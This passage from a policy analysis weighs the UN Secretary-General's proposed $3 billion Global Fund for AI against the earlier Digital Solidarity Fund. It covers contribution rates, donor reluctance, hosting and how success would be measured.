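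In July 2026, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). There is no sign that he had done so by 23 November, when the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The latest evidence of the fund's status is a UN News report from that day, republished by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which mentions the fund only as something Guterres "has proposed". Participants in Bridgetown urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity, and suggested regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives no sum for the investment or the pools. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the proposal.

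### What 0.05% would raise

In the 2025 report, Guterres expected governments and philanthropies to provide the "backbone" of the fund's money. He also suggested that a consortium of large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". This part of the plan most resembles the DSF's 1% contribution, but its rate is 20 to 100 times lower.

| Rate | Transactions needed to raise $3 billion | Payment on $300 billion of transactions |
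| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (the DSF's rate) | $300 billion | $3 billion |
| 0.05% | $6 trillion | $150 million |
| 0.01% | $30 trillion | $30 million |

In New Delhi, Guterres described $3 billion as less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company. That is true of a company with revenue above $300 billion, but 1% was the DSF's rate, and Guterres's proposal uses lower ones. If transactions mean revenue, raising $3 billion in a year would take 20 companies with revenue of $300 billion at the higher rate of 0.05%, far more than exist, and 100 at the lower rate of 0.01%.

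The fund would not need all the money in one year, however. A consortium with combined revenue of $2 trillion, which a handful of the largest companies could reach, would pay $1 billion a year at 0.05% and meet the target in three years. At 0.01% it would take 15 years, much longer than the two to four years that Guterres had in mind.

These sums also depend on what counts as a transaction, which the report does not define. If an online marketplace keeps $15 of a $100 sale, at 0.05% it would owe five cents if the fund counted the whole sale, and less than one cent if it counted only the marketplace's own revenue. Counting whole sales makes it much easier to reach trillions of dollars in transactions, but it costs the marketplace a third of 1% of its revenue. Companies would presumably prefer that the fund count only their revenue.

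Guterres acknowledged that the contribution would be "donation-based rather than taxation-based", unlike the Unitaid ticket charge and universal service funds that inspired it, but he did not estimate how much less a donation would raise. The report's main text does not mention the DSF, which was a closer precedent than either because it also sought a small voluntary percentage of technology transactions to reduce a digital divide.

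### Who has mentioned the DSF

Few people seem to have compared the two funds in public. The clearest example comes from an event at UN headquarters on 15 December 2025, held alongside the twenty-year review of WSIS. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit whose members helped organise the event, published notes of the discussion.

Yu Ping Chan, who heads digital partnerships at the UN Development Programme, said that some financing mechanisms had succeeded and others had not, and named the DSF as a notable failure. Nandini Chami of IT for Change listed it with two other proposals from the 2003 summit that "have not taken off": that rich countries meet their aid targets and that creditors cancel poor countries' debts. According to the notes, neither explained why the fund had failed or argued that the Global Fund for AI would fail for the same reason.

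Chami used the example to argue that governments should be free to tax the digital economy. She said that private companies do not invest in risky projects with low returns, such as digital infrastructure for the poorest people, and that public money meant to attract private investors has mostly attracted more public money. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, also looked for money that companies would have to pay. She asked whether licence fees on 5G operators or charges on domain names could pay for public statistics.

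Quintin Chou Lambert, of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, replied that people should also consider what had changed in twenty years. The stakes for countries are now much higher, he said, and people understand the economics of data better than they did then. The proposed contribution was "banking on the idea" that even "a fraction of the 1%" would raise a tremendous amount without large platforms noticing. (He may have meant the DSF's 1%, but the notes don't make this clear.)

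Higher stakes give poor countries more reason to want the money, but they don't necessarily give platforms more reason to pay it. His remark about the rate is a better reply. The DSF's contribution could take a fifth of the profit on a contract from a supplier with a 5% margin. At 0.05% of revenue, the same supplier would lose 1% of its profit, and a large platform with a higher margin would lose a smaller share. Customers would not notice this, but a company with $300 billion in annual revenue would still notice paying $150 million a year.

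South Africa's representative, Nonkqubela Thathakahle Jordan-Dyani, supported a proposal for a new task force on financing. Governments had set up the last one in 2003.

### Would the platforms pay?

Buyers could choose whether to include the DSF's clause in a contract, but a supplier that won such a contract had to pay. Nobody could require the platforms to contribute to the proposed Global Fund for AI, so in this respect it is weaker than the DSF.

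The Global Fund for AI would need far fewer parties to agree than the DSF did. The DSF had to persuade thousands of cities and ministries one at a time, while five or six platforms could each promise to pay on condition that the others did too, and could easily check whether the others had paid. Large platforms would also recover more of the benefit than the DSF's suppliers could. A company that sells a third of the world's cloud computing can expect a good share of any new demand for it, whereas a firm that sold computers to the city of Geneva could expect almost nothing from new customers in Burundi. The free-rider problem is therefore smaller among a few dominant companies, though it does not disappear. But the fund would depend heavily on each of them, as Unitaid did on France.

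Guterres's case for paying closely resembles the one that Segond, the DSF's president, made for the 1% contribution. In the United Nations report, Guterres argues that neglected regions will become new markets, and that AI capacity-building is not charity but "an investment in shared prosperity". Yet he also explains that returns in the poorest countries are often too low to attract private investors, which is why they need a fund. Both claims can be true if the benefits arrive late or go to companies that did not pay for them, but then each company still has a reason to let others pay.

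Platforms can also help in ways that benefit them more directly. The report proposes a service to match countries with donated compute, training and expertise, which companies could provide cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A cloud company that gives a university free computing time teaches students to use its own products. Companies would naturally prefer this to giving cash to a common fund, which might spend it with a competitor.

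### Would governments?

Since governments and philanthropies are to provide most of the money, the fund could survive without the platforms but probably not without donors. The DSF also came to depend mainly on gifts, though its founders had not planned this.

The Global Fund for AI has better political backing than the DSF had. The UN Secretary-General is promoting it, whereas Senegal and a few cities promoted the DSF against the wishes of most rich governments. By July 2026, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a related UN network on AI capacity, according to Global Issues. But nominating a centre does not put money in the fund. About 200 cities and towns backed the DSF, and very few are known to have paid.

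Rich countries' aid budgets are under pressure. At the December 2025 event, Matthew McNaughton of Co-Develop, an organisation that supports public digital infrastructure, said that the golden age of development aid was over and that donor countries had little appetite for spending much more. The United States is also wary of UN work on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). He was talking about rules rather than aid, so this is only indirect evidence about the fund. But a government that objects to a UN role in governing AI seems unlikely to be an early donor to a UN fund that would, among other things, help countries take part in that work.

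Announcements of large funds are not good evidence of donor support either. In early 2025, the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. This is 20 times Guterres's target, and about three-quarters of what the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has received since 2002. In his report, Guterres warned that several recent announcements, which he did not name, had no clear source of money. He also calculated that even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from recent initiatives.

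Most of the other headline figures are for investment rather than aid, including the European Union's €200 billion AI programme, which the report also mentions. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a white paper from Oxford on how to pay for compute, data and algorithms, separates pledges earmarked for AI capacity in poorer countries from commercial spending on AI infrastructure. Only the earmarked pledges resemble the funding that the Global Fund for AI needs.

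Guterres's report includes one design that would make voluntary promises more reliable. Governments that donate to the International Finance Facility for Immunisation sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by these pledges. The vaccine alliance Gavi gets the money immediately, and the donors' later payments repay the bondholders. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the facility's first five years.

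Governments sign such pledges voluntarily but can't easily withdraw afterwards. The DSF had nothing comparable. The bonds only bring forward money that donors have already agreed to give, so they cannot help a fund without donors. They also suit vaccines better than AI chips, because a vaccinated child stays protected for years, while chips may be out of date long before a donor has finished paying for them. Training and datasets might be a better use of borrowed money than data centres, which the report suggests.

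### Host, purpose and time limit

Guterres proposed a trust fund run by an existing administrative agent, rather than a new foundation with its own office. A committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide its decisions, and independent experts would assess proposals. This would avoid some of the DSF's fixed costs, but committees, expert panels and evaluations are expensive too. Suppose they cost $20 million a year. Over four years, they would use less than 3% of a $3 billion fund but 80% of a $100 million one. The UN could therefore repeat the DSF's problem with overheads if it built the full structure before raising the money.

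Hosting the Global Fund for AI at the UN would not necessarily attract more money. The advisory body noted that existing UN funds, such as the Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund, struggle to raise money from companies. It added that these funds have little expertise in AI and do not always give money to organisations outside the UN.

Guterres wants contributions and decisions to be public, and recommends an annual report on results. The DSF is not known to have done as much. But his report also provides for financial reporting "in the aggregate", showing the fund's overall spending. If that means a single total, outsiders could not tell how much went to administration, which is the main thing they still don't know about the DSF.

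The Global Fund for AI has a clearer purpose than the DSF. The DSF's projects ranged from telemedicine to electronic waste, whereas the new fund would bring each country up to a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, with a national strategy for using them. It would also have far more to spend. Its $3 billion would provide about $33 million for each of the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, if divided equally. The DSF reserved 60% of its money for the least developed countries, which would have given each of them less than $80,000.

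Success would still be hard to measure. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, and a fund could quickly reduce that figure by paying consultants to write strategies, without necessarily increasing those countries' capacity. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in November 2026 that compute, models and training numbers are only a partial measure of capacity. Countries also need expertise, relevant data, and institutions that can evaluate and govern AI systems. These goals are sensible but harder to explain to a donor than a week of HIV treatment.

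The panel's brief does suggest useful work for a much smaller fund, which could support native speakers in writing test questions for AI systems. These systems perform worse in many languages that their developers have neglected, and people can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. The questions can reveal these failures, and writing them probably costs far less than building a data centre. The DSF's best-documented work was similarly modest, since it studied electronic waste with partners that already had the expertise.

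Guterres also suggested that the fund could be temporary, with set goals and a plan for closing once it had met them. This might help it raise money. The DSF found it easier to get fixed sums than an open-ended 1%, and a platform that would refuse to pay indefinitely might agree to pay for four years. But the report acknowledges that AI skills need constant updating and "ongoing investment", so recipient governments would have to take over the costs when the fund closed. Guterres expects them to qualify more easily for development loans by then, but more borrowing may not help countries already deep in debt.

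### Was the DSF too small to prove much?

The DSF is limited evidence of how the proposed fund would fare. It was a single fund that raised about $6.4 million, and Guterres is asking for nearly 500 times as much. Most rich governments had opposed it before it opened. It paid Swiss salaries out of a tiny income, and its leaders quarrelled over its management. Technology companies are also much richer now than they were in 2005, so a contribution that would have been generous then might be a minor expense today.

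The DSF also did not really test whether large technology companies would donate directly. Senegal had hoped for such donations in 2003, but the DSF's founders relied on the 1% clause instead, and the donors that ITU listed were all public bodies. The fund's failure is therefore better evidence about cities and ministries than about a consortium of platforms.

The Digital Solidarity Fund's poor management is a weaker reason to dismiss the precedent, because most buyers and rich governments had declined to take part long before the dispute over the secretariat. The fund was small largely because of those refusals, so its size can't explain them away. The Global Fund for AI could have an excellent host and still receive very little if donors and platforms also decline. A platform could provide much better evidence that the new fund would fare differently by publicly committing to a rate, but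 none appears to have done so.
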